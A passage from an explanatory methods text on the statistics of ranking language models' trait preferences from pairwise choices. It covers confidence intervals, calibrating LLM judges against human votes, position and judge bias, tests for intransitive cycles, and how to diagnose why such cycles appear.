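A boundary between two tiers of traits is justified only if every trait above it is clearly stronger than every trait below it. A crowded list may have no such boundary, because each trait can be too close to its neighbours to separate even when the top and bottom traits are far apart. With a threshold of 118 points, for example, a trait at 1000 can't be separated from one at 1100 or one at 900, although those two differ clearly from each other.

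It is usually better to choose a cut-off in advance and sort the traits into those clearly above it, those clearly below it and those undecided. Sargent and colleagues do this for the top k, counting a trait as in if its worst possible rank is k or better, and out if its best possible rank is worse than k. In the bell-curve example, about 31 traits are clearly in the top half, 31 clearly in the bottom half and 82 undecided. The trait rated 1300 is certain to be in the top 20 but not the top 10.

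*Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) derives similar ranges from Tukey's honest significant difference test, a standard method for comparing many averages, and allows for exact ties. The same ranges can be used to list, for example, all the traits that could be first.

Researchers can also test whether tiers hold when doubtful labels are counted in favour of the lower-ranked model. In *What Proves You Wrong*, the judge's verdict changed with the order of the proposals in 250 of 1,200 comparisons. Awarding all 250 to the lower-ranked model swapped the top two models and swapped the bottom two, but the top two still beat the bottom two. A trait study could run the same test on replies where two judges disagree.

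### Calibrated intervals for an uncertain judge

All the intervals so far describe what would happen if the same judge labelled more replies. They don't cover the difference between that judge's ratings and the ones people would give. Kargi and Salinas estimated that difference for 55 language models on Chatbot Arena, where human votes provide a reference rating. They used conformal prediction, which sets the width of new intervals from the size of past errors:

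1. Calculate each model's rating from a judge's verdicts, with a bootstrap standard error, and its rating from human votes.
2. Divide the absolute difference between the two ratings by the standard error.
3. For a 90% interval, find a multiplier large enough to cover about 90% of these ratios, with a small allowance for the limited number of models.
4. Give a new model its judge-based rating, plus or minus that multiplier times its standard error.

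The study tested eight judges, using 27 models to set the multiplier and 28 to check it. The intervals contained the human rating about as often as intended, but they were wide, with medians of 132 to 261 points depending on the judge. The judges usually ranked the models much as people did but exaggerated the gaps, rating strong models too high and weak ones too low.

Much of the exaggeration came from treating every verdict as a full win. Each judge had scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and when the lead was narrow, the judges agreed with human votes little more often than chance. Kargi and Salinas therefore replaced each verdict with a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−βs), where s is the score difference and β is a number fitted to human votes. With β at 0.5, a lead of one point counts as a 62% win and a lead of four points as an 88% win. The median widths fell to between 74 and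 143 points, and the average error fell from 46 points to 18.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. With the same multiplier, coverage on two other collections of votes was 71% and 82% instead of the intended 90%. Recalculating the multiplier from human ratings in each new collection raised coverage to about 94%.

For a trait profile, people would have to label enough replies to produce human-based ratings for a random sample of traits. With 347 labels per trait, each of these ratings would have an error of about 19 points, which would widen the final intervals. The judge would also have to score how strongly a reply shows each trait, instead of just naming one.

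Sargent and colleagues offer another way to use a limited number of human labels. They estimate the judge's average error for each pair from the comparisons people have labelled, and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. The method gives the judge's verdicts on a pair more weight the better they predict human choices, and relies on the human labels when they predict those choices badly. The resulting intervals are for the ratings that human choices would produce.

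### What the intervals leave out

Without human labels, no interval can account for the judge's bias, because more verdicts from the same judge repeat the same bias. Kargi and Salinas cite a leaderboard on which Gemini 2.5's win rate was 79% (±2 points) with one judge and 49% (±2.5 points) with another. The change of judge moved the model from second place to eighth, even though each margin was accurate for its own judge.

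The model that writes the test material can have a similar effect. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked 21 language models by how well they spotted the flawed conversation in a pair. When Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the writer of the conversations, GPT-5.5 dropped from second to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order. This is relevant to the character-training study by Maiya and colleagues because the judge in that study also wrote the training replies.

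Position bias shrinks rating gaps even with balanced orders. Liu and colleagues calculate that it multiplies the gap between closely matched options by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between the shares of first and second choices when the options are equally good. If a tested model picks the first of two equally attractive traits 75% of the time, D is 0.5, and a true gap of 50 points appears as about 38. Collecting more choices only narrows the interval around 38, unless the fit includes a position term. Liu and colleagues also found that GLM 4.5 Air, the judge in both trait studies, showed no measurable sensitivity to answer quality on held-out prompts until they allowed for position. In that test it chose the better of two answers, a task where position bias arises more easily than in labelling one reply, but the order in which the judge sees the two trait names is still worth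 checking.

Prompt wording is another source of error that resampling can't detect, because every choice in a run uses the same instructions. When Kargi and Salinas changed only the scoring scale in one judge's prompt from 1–10 to 0–1, the average error of the ordinary ratings rose from 31 to 59 points. System prompts can matter even more. In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues gave five models five personas, and the personas accounted for 79% of the variation in their scores. A persona changes behaviour far more than a reworded instruction would, so 79% is closer to an upper limit. A researcher can measure the effect of wording by repeating the run with several wordings and reporting the spread of each gap alongside its interval.

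An interval computed from a fitted rating model can't show that the rating model is wrong. In the cyclic example, with 100 times as many choices at the same win rates, the error in the rating gap between methodical and supportive would shrink from 38 points to 4. The interval would run from about 9 to 25 points, even though the tested model would still choose methodical over supportive at odds of 2 to 1.

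## Testing whether a single ranking fits the choices

To test whether a single ranking fits the choices, a researcher has to check the results for individual pairs and triples of traits, not just the fitted ratings.

### Counting cycles

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the classic count in 1940. For each pair, note which trait won the majority of the choices. If there are n traits and trait i beat aᵢ of the others, then

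cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2

The first term is the number of triples, and the second is the number of ordered triples. An ordered triple has exactly one trait that beats the other two, and trait i does so in aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2 triples. In a cyclic triple, no trait beats the other two. In the original example, the traits beat 3, 2, 1 and 0 others, which gives 4 − (3 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0 cycles. If poetic beats methodical, the first three traits beat two others each, which gives 4 − 3 = 1 cycle.

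If every choice were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples would be cyclic on average, because the three choices in a triple can turn out in eight equally likely ways and two of those are cycles. Twenty traits form 1,140 triples, so coin-flipping would produce 285 cycles on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. A count far below 285 rules out coin-flipping but is only weak evidence that a single ranking fits the choices.

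Perfectly ordered preferences produce some cycles too. For methodical, supportive and poetic in the original example, with win probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 4/5 and one choice per pair, the chance of a cycle in one direction or the other is

(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5) + (1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5) = 8/45, or 17.8%

The table shows how often three evenly spaced traits look cyclic when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and a coin decides tied majorities.

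| Gap between neighbours (points) | 1 choice per pair | 45 choices per pair | 96 choices per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 60 | 23% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 120 | 18% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The right benchmark for the number of cycles is the number that the fitted ratings predict. The researcher simulates choices from the fitted probabilities on the same schedule of pairs, counts the cycles, repeats this a thousand times, and checks where the real count falls among the simulated counts.

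Even with a proper benchmark, the Kendall-Smith count can easily miss cycles. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, simulated 30 items with ten comparisons per pair and planted two overlapping cycles. The count detected the lack of fit in 8% of runs, barely above the 5% expected from false alarms. A test based on the gaps between observed and fitted results detected it in 82%. Their simulated comparisons had margins of victory, so the two tests may differ by a different amount on trait choices, which record only wins and losses.

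The direction of the cycles is more informative than their number. Under the Bradley-Terry model, single choices among three traits are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction, because the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are πA/πB, πB/πC and πC/πA, which multiply to 1. The 8/45 above therefore splits into 4/45 for each direction. In the cyclic example, where each trait beats the next with probability 2/3, one direction has a probability of 8/27 (30%) and the other 1/27 (4%). The total of 33% is not much above the coin-flipping rate, but one direction is eight times as likely as the other.

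For this check, with 45 choices per pair, the first choice from each of the three pairs forms one round, the second choice from each forms the next, and so on. The cyclic example should give about 13 cycles in one direction and 2 in the other. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. The check needs repeated choices on the same triple, so it should use data from the dense run.

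### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

A single ranking should predict the results for pairs left out of the fit. In the cyclic example, we can leave out the 45 choices between methodical and poetic and fit the other five pairs. Those five agree perfectly with worths of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so the fit predicts that methodical will beat poetic 36 times, but it won only 15. In Elo points, the fit predicts a lead of 241 with a standard error of 61, while the direct choices give a deficit of 120 with a standard error of 55. The difference of 361 points is 4.4 times its standard error of 82.

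With a longer list, the researcher leaves out a tenth of the pairs at a time, making sure that the remaining pairs still link all the traits. Leaving out whole pairs is best because, if some choices between methodical and poetic stay in the data, a richer model used for comparison can memorise that pair's win rate.

The share of choices predicted correctly can make a good fit look poor or a poor fit look good. In the original four-trait example, someone who knew every win probability exactly would predict only 75% of individual choices correctly, because the tested model's choices are partly random. A fit can also predict the majority choice correctly for every pair but get the probabilities wrong, for example by predicting 55% where the model chooses a trait 90% of the time. Log loss penalises both wrong majorities and wrong probabilities. It can be compared with the log loss from applying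 the same procedure to choices simulated from the fitted ratings.

### Comparing the fit with a richer model

The likelihood-ratio test compares the Bradley-Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own win probability. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

G² = 2 × Σ wᵢⱼ × ln(wᵢⱼ / expected wins of i over j)

where the sum runs over every pair in both directions. If the Bradley-Terry model is right and each pair has plenty of choices, G² follows a chi-square distribution with (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, the number of extra probabilities in the richer model. For four traits that is 3, and values above 7.8 are significant at the 5% level.

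The original example gives a G² of zero because its observed and expected wins are identical. The cyclic version gives 20.8, and a value that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 studies. The methodical-poetic pair contributes 9.4 of the 20.8, more than any other pair, so the test also shows which pair the single ranking fits worst.

The chi-square table is unreliable when pairs have only one or two choices each, as in a broad run. The researcher can instead simulate choices from the fitted ratings many times, refitting the ratings and recalculating G² each time. A handful of real cycles can also go undetected in a long list, because the richer model has so many extra probabilities (10,153 for 144 traits). For comparisons with margins, Singh and Davidov prove that a test on the whole list can't detect cyclic triples if their number grows more slowly than the number of items.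 They recommend testing a small group of suspect items chosen in advance, which a dense run of 20 traits does.

An uneven schedule also weakens the test. In another of their simulations, a few pairs had 10 or 20 comparisons and the rest had about two or three. Testing all pairs detected a planted cycle 11% of the time, while testing only the heavily compared pairs detected it 68% of the time. No test of this kind works if the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, because ratings can then match every result exactly.

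A simpler alternative adds a cyclic term for one suspected triple. This term is an extra column in the logistic regression, coded +1 when methodical faces supportive, supportive faces poetic, or poetic faces methodical, −1 when the same pairs are listed in reverse order, and 0 otherwise. The test then has one degree of freedom, and the log-likelihood still has a single peak. Other models produce cycles by giving each trait several numbers, such as separate scores for attack and defence. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model of that general kind can have a concave log-likelihood. A single peak is therefore not guaranteed, and the researcher should start the fit from several points.

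If the test rejects a single ranking, researchers should repeat it on new data before naming the traits responsible. Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected a single ranking in all of them, but the teams in the cycles kept changing. A team in a cycle one season had a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for the other teams.

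### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

A single ranking can still make sense when the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the choices. Weak stochastic transitivity requires only an order in which the higher trait wins at least half the time in every pair. Strong stochastic transitivity requires more. If methodical beats a third trait at least half the time, and that trait beats poetic at least half the time, then methodical must beat poetic at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. The Bradley-Terry model implies both conditions.

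To establish that a triple violates the weak condition, the researcher has to show that all three majorities are real. In the cyclic example, each trait won 30 of 45 choices against the next. All three majorities are significant at the 5% level, which establishes the cycle, as long as the researcher picked this triple in advance.

Searching for cycles among all 1,140 triples of a 20-trait run requires a stricter threshold of about 4.1 standard errors for every majority. A cycle with win rates of 2/3 would then need more than 200 choices per pair to have an even chance of passing. Picking a few candidate cycles from the broad run and testing only those on new choices requires fewer choices. Finding no significant cycle doesn't show that the traits are ordered, especially if their ratings are close.

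The psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober proposed a different standard in 2011. They asked whether the choices could come from a mixture of orderings, with one consistent ranking governing each choice. For any three options, such a mixture must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

With up to five options, a mixture has to satisfy only these inequalities, but with more options it has to satisfy further conditions. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give two examples of how the inequality differs from weak transitivity. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 form a cycle but satisfy the inequality, while probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.5 violate it without forming a cycle. The cyclic triple in the running example gives 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is exactly the limit, so a mixture could have produced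 it. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits such a mixture to language models' choices.

### Separating the ratings from the cyclic part

The tests so far give only a pass or fail result. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) provides a way to measure how much of the pattern a ranking explains. It treats the results of pairs like differences in height, which add up to zero over any round trip. If ratings explain the log-odds completely, the log-odds also add up to zero around every loop. Any part the ratings don't explain is cyclic.

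Suppose methodical beats supportive 36 times in 45, supportive beats poetic 36 times in 45, and methodical beats poetic only 30 times in 45. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the log-odds in one direction round the loop: 1.39 for methodical over supportive, 1.39 for supportive over poetic, and −0.69 for poetic over methodical.
2. Add them up, which gives 2.08.
3. Divide by three. The cyclic part is 0.69, or 120 points, for each pair.
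4. Subtract the cyclic part from each log-odds. The remainders are 0.69, 0.69 and −1.39, which ratings spaced 120 points apart explain exactly.

These choices contain no cycle, because methodical still beats poetic, but they have a cyclic part. The sum of 2.08 has a standard error of 0.61, which is the square root of the sum of 1/(n × p(1 − p)) over the three pairs. The sum of 2.08 is therefore 3.4 standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence against the Bradley-Terry model if the triple was chosen in advance.

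The next table keeps the same ratings and varies the cyclic part. The middle columns show leads in points, with win probabilities in brackets. The last column shows the gap between neighbours that an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would give with unlimited, evenly spread data.

| Cyclic part | Methodical over supportive, and supportive over poetic | Methodical over poetic | Transitivity | Bradley-Terry gap |
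|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 (67%) | 240 (80%) | Strong | 120 |
| 60 | 180 (74%) | 180 (74%) | Strong, at the limit | 123 |
| 120 | 240 (80%) | 120 (67%) | Weak only | 120 |
| 240 | 360 (89%) | 0 (50%) | Weak, at the limit | 97 |
| 300 | 420 (92%) | −60 (41%) | Cycle | 81 |

For evenly spaced items, Singh and Davidov (2024) show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that strong transitivity holds until the cyclic part exceeds half the gap between neighbouring items, and weak transitivity holds until it exceeds twice that gap. A cyclic part can therefore distort a profile well before it is large enough to produce a cycle.

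The last column differs from 120 because the Bradley-Terry fit matches win totals, and win probabilities aren't proportional to log-odds. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, point out that this discrepancy remains in win-loss data even when the design is balanced. Their model estimates the ratings and the cyclic part together, pulls the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it, and gives the probability that each form of transitivity holds.

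For a longer list with every pair compared, a trait's rating is its average log-odds against all the traits, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part of a pair is its log-odds minus the difference between the two ratings. In the cyclic four-trait example, the cyclic part makes up 26% of the sum of the squared log-odds, and the ratings explain the other 74%. Most of this apparent order comes from arrogant, which lost to all the other traits. Without it, the cyclic part makes up 100%, because the other three traits beat one another in a perfect circle.

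Sampling noise inflates the cyclic part. With n traits and equally noisy pairs, a fraction (n − 2)/n of the noise variance goes into it, which is half for four traits and 90% for 20. With 20 evenly matched traits and 96 choices per pair, noise alone produces a typical cyclic part of about 34 points per pair. The researcher should subtract the expected noise or compare the result with simulations from a Bradley-Terry fit. If one trait in a pair won every time, the log-odds are infinite, so researchers usually add half a win to each side.

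If some pairs of traits were never compared, the method may leave a third, "harmonic" part. Suppose the only comparisons are methodical with supportive, supportive with poetic, poetic with arrogant, and arrogant with methodical. The log-odds around this ring may not add up to zero, but the inconsistency can't be traced to any triple because no three of the traits have all been compared with one another.

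### Evidence from language models

Mazeika and colleagues measured cycles in the preferences of 23 language models among 500 possible events. They drew random triples from the comparisons and calculated how often a model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. The rate fell sharply as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest. A single scale of values also predicted held-out preferences more accurately in larger models. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The appendix they cite for how they sampled triples doesn't describe the method, so it is unclear how many responses determined each majority preference and how many cycles noise would have produced.

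*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend in 20 models. On one data set, based on Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and its cycle rate was −0.67. Position bias may explain part of the trend. Excluding models that strongly favoured one position weakened the correlation to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer significant. On a second data set, the same exclusion left little sign of a trend.

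Wasson and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They asked five models which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was morally worse. Each described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care, so a full set had 21 pairs. They wrote the test at six levels of severity and presented each version in both orders, which gave 60 sets across the five models. They read the probability that a model assigned to each option instead of sampling answers, so the results contain no sampling noise.

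Every set of choices was tested against three models. The weak-utility model requires a single ranking in which the higher-ranked option of every pair is chosen at least half the time. The high-certainty model raises that threshold to 90%, and the third model allows a mixture of rankings.

| Specification | Sets that passed (of 60) | GPT-5.2's sets that passed (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | 36 | 10 |
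| High certainty | 8 | 6 |
| Mixture of orderings | 13 | 5 |

The weak-utility result is better than it looks. A set fails if even one of its 35 triples is cyclic, and only 0.24% of sets would pass if the majorities were random. The paper's detailed results list 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.9%. That is close to the under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues found in the largest models, although the two papers draw almost opposite conclusions.

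The high-certainty test depends more on how decisive the choices are than on whether they follow a consistent order. Under a Bradley-Terry model, passing requires neighbouring principles to be at least 382 points apart, which puts the first and last of the seven about 2,300 points apart. The running example fails this test even though its order is perfect.

The mixture result is stronger evidence against a single scale. Bradley-Terry probabilities always satisfy the mixture conditions, so the 47 sets that failed can't fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly. But without sampling noise, even trivial departures count as failures. For example, probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.99 violate the inequality, although the order is hardly in doubt.

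Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. Position bias can even create a ranking. If methodical always appears before supportive and poetic, and supportive always appears before poetic, a model that always takes the first option will seem to have perfectly ordered preferences. If the order is random, the same model will produce cycles as often as coin flips would. A test of transitivity therefore needs to show each pair equally often in both orders.

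When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak-utility and mixture tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixture test on its averages, although none of its separate sets had passed. They call this an aggregation artifact and say that the averaged rankings matched none of the separate sets, but in their table GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its separate rankings at one level of severity, in both orders. Averaging made Llama 4's results worse, producing 11 cyclic triples out of a possible 14, while no separate set had more than five.

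The models in these tests answered without a reasoning step, and they may not have treated each description as an example of the intended principle. The lesson about pooling still applies to trait profiles, which combine choices made on thousands of different messages. A ranking that fits the pooled choices may not fit the choices made on requests for code alone, or for advice alone.

### Options of similar appeal

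A low cycle rate over very different options is weak evidence about similar ones. An asteroid strike loses to both a kayak and a new apartment, so those three can't form a cycle, however the model chooses between the kayak and the apartment. A random sample from the 500 events contains many such triples, which lower the rate. Traits such as poetic, contemplative and playful don't include an option that is so easy to reject.

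The same departure from a single ranking produces fewer cycles when the ratings are more widely spread. For a rough estimate, suppose the cyclic part of every triple is 60 points, in a random direction, and the ratings are spread evenly over some range. With unlimited data, about 4% of triples would be cyclic if the range were 600 points, and about 0.2% if it were 3,000, a difference of more than a factor of 20.

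In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) had GPT-5.1 compare all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, the same number of items as in the trait list, ten times each. Of the triples he sampled, 99.78% were transitive. But he had written the scenarios in threes, with one following an educational principle, one neutral and one contradicting it. Only 11% of random triples contain three scenarios of the same kind. If all the cycles were among those, about 2% of same-kind triples would be cyclic, compared with 0.22% of all sampled triples.

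Cycle rates are higher when the options are more alike. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of different answers to the same question and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Noise alone produces a rate of 17.8% for options 120 points apart with one choice per pair, so these figures don't prove that the judges' preferences were really cyclic. They do show that a rate of under 1% for options as different as kayaks and asteroids reveals little about closer comparisons.

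For a trait profile, the cycle rate should therefore come from triples of closely rated traits, for example those within 100 points of one another. It should be compared with the rate for the same triples in simulations from the fitted ratings. Both rates should exclude unpopular traits such as arrogant and foolish. If the observed rate is still clearly higher than the simulated one, the next step is to find out whether the cycles come from the tested model, the judge or the design of the test.

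## Finding out why trait choices form a cycle

Suppose the cycle in the running example has survived the checks for noise. The tested model chose methodical over supportive, supportive over poetic, and poetic over methodical, each in 30 of 45 choices. The model's preferences may really be circular, but at least four other causes can produce the same table of wins. Each cause would lead to a different result when the researcher changes one part of the test.

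### Position bias

A model could like the three traits equally but favour whichever comes first in the prompt, at odds of 2 to 1. If the prompts put methodical before supportive, supportive before poetic, and poetic before methodical, each first-listed trait should win about 30 of its 45 choices, which are the numbers in the cyclic example. With the same prompts, a model that always takes the first option would produce a perfect cycle, with each first-listed trait winning all 45.

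To test for this, the researcher reverses the order within each pair and runs the same number of choices again. This reverses a cycle caused by position, so that supportive beats methodical, poetic beats supportive, and methodical beats poetic, but it doesn't change the direction of a cycle in the preferences themselves. The researcher can measure how much each contributes by adding up the log-odds around the loop for both orders. In the example, the sum is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08 in the original order, and it would be −2.08 in the reversed order if position were the only cause. If the two sums were instead 3 and 1, preference would contribute their average, 2, and position would contribute half their difference, 1.

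Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used the same correction for single pairs. They asked 12 language models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer with one letter. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the 12 models gave one of the letters more than 95% of the probability on average. After averaging over both orders, Buchanan and Foster looked at sets of three portfolios where a model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third. Each model also preferred the first to the third in between 86% and 100% of these sets, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

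The effect of position depended on how close the options were. For the seven models with downloadable weights, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same position after the two options were swapped.

| Type of pair | Choices decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Portfolios of about equal value to the model | 42% |

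The paper's main text says that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, but the 14% for ordinary trade-offs contradicts this. These figures suggest that position is a likely explanation for a cycle among closely rated traits, but an unlikely one for a surprising result between methodical and arrogant.

The size of the bias also depends on the prompt, so a researcher can't measure it once and reuse the figure. When Buchanan and Foster put the portfolios into a compact table, the small model Ministral 3 chose the less favoured letter in 36% of choices between identical options, up from 4%. But its consistency score for sets of three fell from 99% to 89%, so a prompt that reduces position bias can still produce more cycles.

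The evidence on whether reasoning reduces position bias is mixed. *AI Revealed Preferences* tested 20 models by asking which of two questions or work tasks they preferred, then having them start on the one they chose. On Quora questions, it reports an average position bias of 94 Elo points for models that could reason before answering and 230 for those that couldn't. These were different models, so something other than reasoning may explain the gap. Buchanan and Foster tested four small models with and without asking for an explanation before the choice, and asking for one increased the bias in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds of choosing the first of two equal options rose from 1.2:1 to about 14:1.

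Position bias also complicates the finding that more capable models tend to have fewer cycles. This trend weakened when *AI Revealed Preferences* left out the most biased models. On the Quora questions, it left out six of the 20 models, each with a bias of at least 200 points. A 200-point bias is enough to make a model pick one position 76% of the time when the two options are otherwise equal.

Dropping the six models was a crude correction because all six answered without reasoning, so the exclusion also changed the mix of models. Averaging each pair over both orders would have been better, but each model chose from each pair only once. With one choice per pair, models with weak preferences also produce more cycles by chance, and the same study found that less capable models had weaker preferences, so some of the trend would appear even if every model had a perfectly consistent ranking.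 The study supports the claim that capable models choose more predictably, but it can't show that their underlying preferences are less circular.

### Different messages behind different pairs

The best trait for a reply depends on what the user wants. Suppose the choices between methodical and supportive mostly used requests for instructions, those between supportive and poetic mostly used messages from people who were upset, and those between poetic and methodical mostly used requests for wedding toasts. A sensible model would favour methodical over supportive, supportive over poetic, and poetic over methodical. The table of wins would show a cycle even though each choice was reasonable.

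*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates how context can mislead an observer. An adviser always picks the meeting place nearest to that day's classroom, and teaches in a different building on each of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. The choices on any single day can't form a cycle, because they follow distance. A student repeatedly offers the adviser two of three places, and suspects irrational preferences because the adviser picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times in 30.

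A small set of messages makes such accidents likely. Suppose the tested model always chooses methodical over poetic on practical requests and poetic over methodical on personal ones. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the traits are evenly matched overall. But if the researcher draws five messages for this pair and uses each nine times, there is a 38% chance that at least four of the five will be of the same kind. One trait would then win at least 36 of the 45 choices, which is at least four standard errors from an even split if the researcher treats the choices as independent.

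The re-run uses the same set of messages for all three pairs, with every message appearing equally often in each. If the cycle disappears, the original mix of messages caused it. If it remains, the researcher should calculate the win rates separately for each kind of message. A cycle that appears only when the choices are pooled suggests that the model ranks the traits differently for different kinds of message. A cycle within a single kind, such as requests for instructions, needs another explanation.

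### Judge errors that differ between pairs

Cycles are more likely when the judge confuses one particular pair of traits. Random judge errors shrink every majority without reversing any, and a judge that overuses the label "poetic" equally against every other trait usually still produces a consistent ranking.

Suppose the tested model chooses supportive over methodical 56% of the time, methodical over poetic 56%, and supportive over poetic 61%. These preferences fit a single ranking of supportive, methodical, poetic. Supportive replies often use warm, vivid language, and the judge's only mistake is to label 30% of them as poetic when poetic is the other option. Supportive is then recorded as beating poetic only 43% of the time (0.61 × 0.7), so poetic appears to beat supportive and the labels form a cycle. This happens because the error reverses the recorded preference between the first and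 last traits in the ranking, whereas reversing it between two neighbours, such as supportive and methodical, would only have swapped their places.

The simplest check is to have a different judge label the same replies. Because the replies stay the same, any change in the cycle must come from the labels. Two language models can make the same mistakes, however, so people should also label at least a sample of the replies from the three pairs.

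The researcher can also measure the errors directly by telling the tested model which trait to adopt and counting how often the judge recognises it. If the judge labels a share a of supportive replies as poetic, and a share b of poetic replies as supportive, then

true share of supportive = (recorded share − b) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this gives 0.427 / 0.7, which recovers the original 61%. The method may underestimate the errors, because a model told to be supportive may express the trait more clearly than one that picks it freely.

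Judges can also be inconsistent when they compare two replies. Xu, Ruis and colleagues asked two older OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, to compare three chatbots' answers to the same instructions (*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed widely in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were inconsistent on 21% to 23% of instructions, regardless of how much the chatbots differed in quality.

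These figures overstate the number of true cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any verdict between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and counted a set as inconsistent if, for example, A beat B and B beat C but A only tied with C. Without that tie range, the rates were 0.25% to 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 0.25% to 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the apparent difference between the judges therefore came from near-ties.

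In the same experiment, judge inconsistency was closely associated with position bias. For the three similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 of about 805 instructions, and those 217 included only one of the 68 inconsistent cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause and that the judge's criteria may be circular for answers of similar quality. In this group, one case is weak evidence for that. The other 67 don't prove that position bias caused the inconsistency either, because verdicts on closely matched answers are more likely both to change with the order and to form cycles.

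Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over both orders reduced inconsistent cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. The reduction was smallest for the most similar chatbots. Xu and colleagues also pooled the verdicts for 20 chatbots across all the instructions. They found no cycle when they used both orders with two calls for each, but at least one when they used a single call in a random order.

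A trait judge usually reads one reply, but its prompt still lists two trait names in some order. If that order always matches the order in the tested model's prompt, the judge's position bias adds to the model's, and the researcher can't tell them apart. Varying the two orders independently separates them and gives four combinations for each pair.

### Choices between equally attractive traits

The trait test has no option for "no preference", so if a model is indifferent between poetic, playful and contemplative, something else has to settle each choice. Random choices would even out with more data, but small habits would persist and could form a cycle. The model might pick playful over poetic because a joke fits better into a short reply, poetic over contemplative because an image is quicker to write than a reflection, and contemplative over playful because a contemplative tone is safer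 on serious topics.

With enough data, even a trivial cycle becomes statistically significant. If each of three traits beats the next 55% of the time, a gap of only 35 Elo points, about 400 choices per pair will establish all three majorities. The cycle is real, but it reflects how the model chooses between traits it favors almost equally.

*Mind the Gap* provides indirect evidence that forced choices often hide indifference. The study asked 24 language models to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, but also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of these two answers in 48% to 100% of the comparisons. Allowing these answers often made the ranking from the remaining choices agree better with the ranking from the models' forced choices in realistic dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about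 0.2 to 0.7.

Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well instead lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because they took sides too rarely to produce a stable ranking. More capable models showed closer agreement between the two rankings only when the value comparisons allowed neutral answers and the dilemmas didn't. The study measured agreement between rankings and didn't count cycles, so it shows that indifference is common but not how often it makes preferences look circular.

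For the trait test, the re-run adds a third option, which is to adopt neither trait and answer as usual. A judge would struggle to recognise this choice from the reply, since a model's usual manner may already look methodical. The tested model can therefore write 1, 2 or "neither" on the first line, which the researcher removes before the judge sees the reply. The researcher can then compare the model's declared choices with the judge's labels. If the declared choices follow a consistent order but the labels form a cycle, the cycle comes from how the model expresses the traits or how the judge labels them.

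A high share of "neither" answers is evidence that the model is indifferent only if it uses the option selectively. The re-run should include a pair with a clear favourite, such as methodical and arrogant. If the model answers "neither" there as well, it may be avoiding the question. The share of "neither" answers is also more informative than the cycle rate among the remaining choices, because that rate excludes every trial where the model didn't pick a trait.

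A neutral option can make choices depend more on position. When Xu and colleagues let a judge that reasoned before answering declare ties, the number of inconsistent cases, counted without the tie band, rose from 47 to 92. Part of that increase follows from their definition of inconsistency, because more ties produce more cases that fit it. Still, the researcher should keep both orders balanced when adding the option.

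### Comparing traits on different attributes

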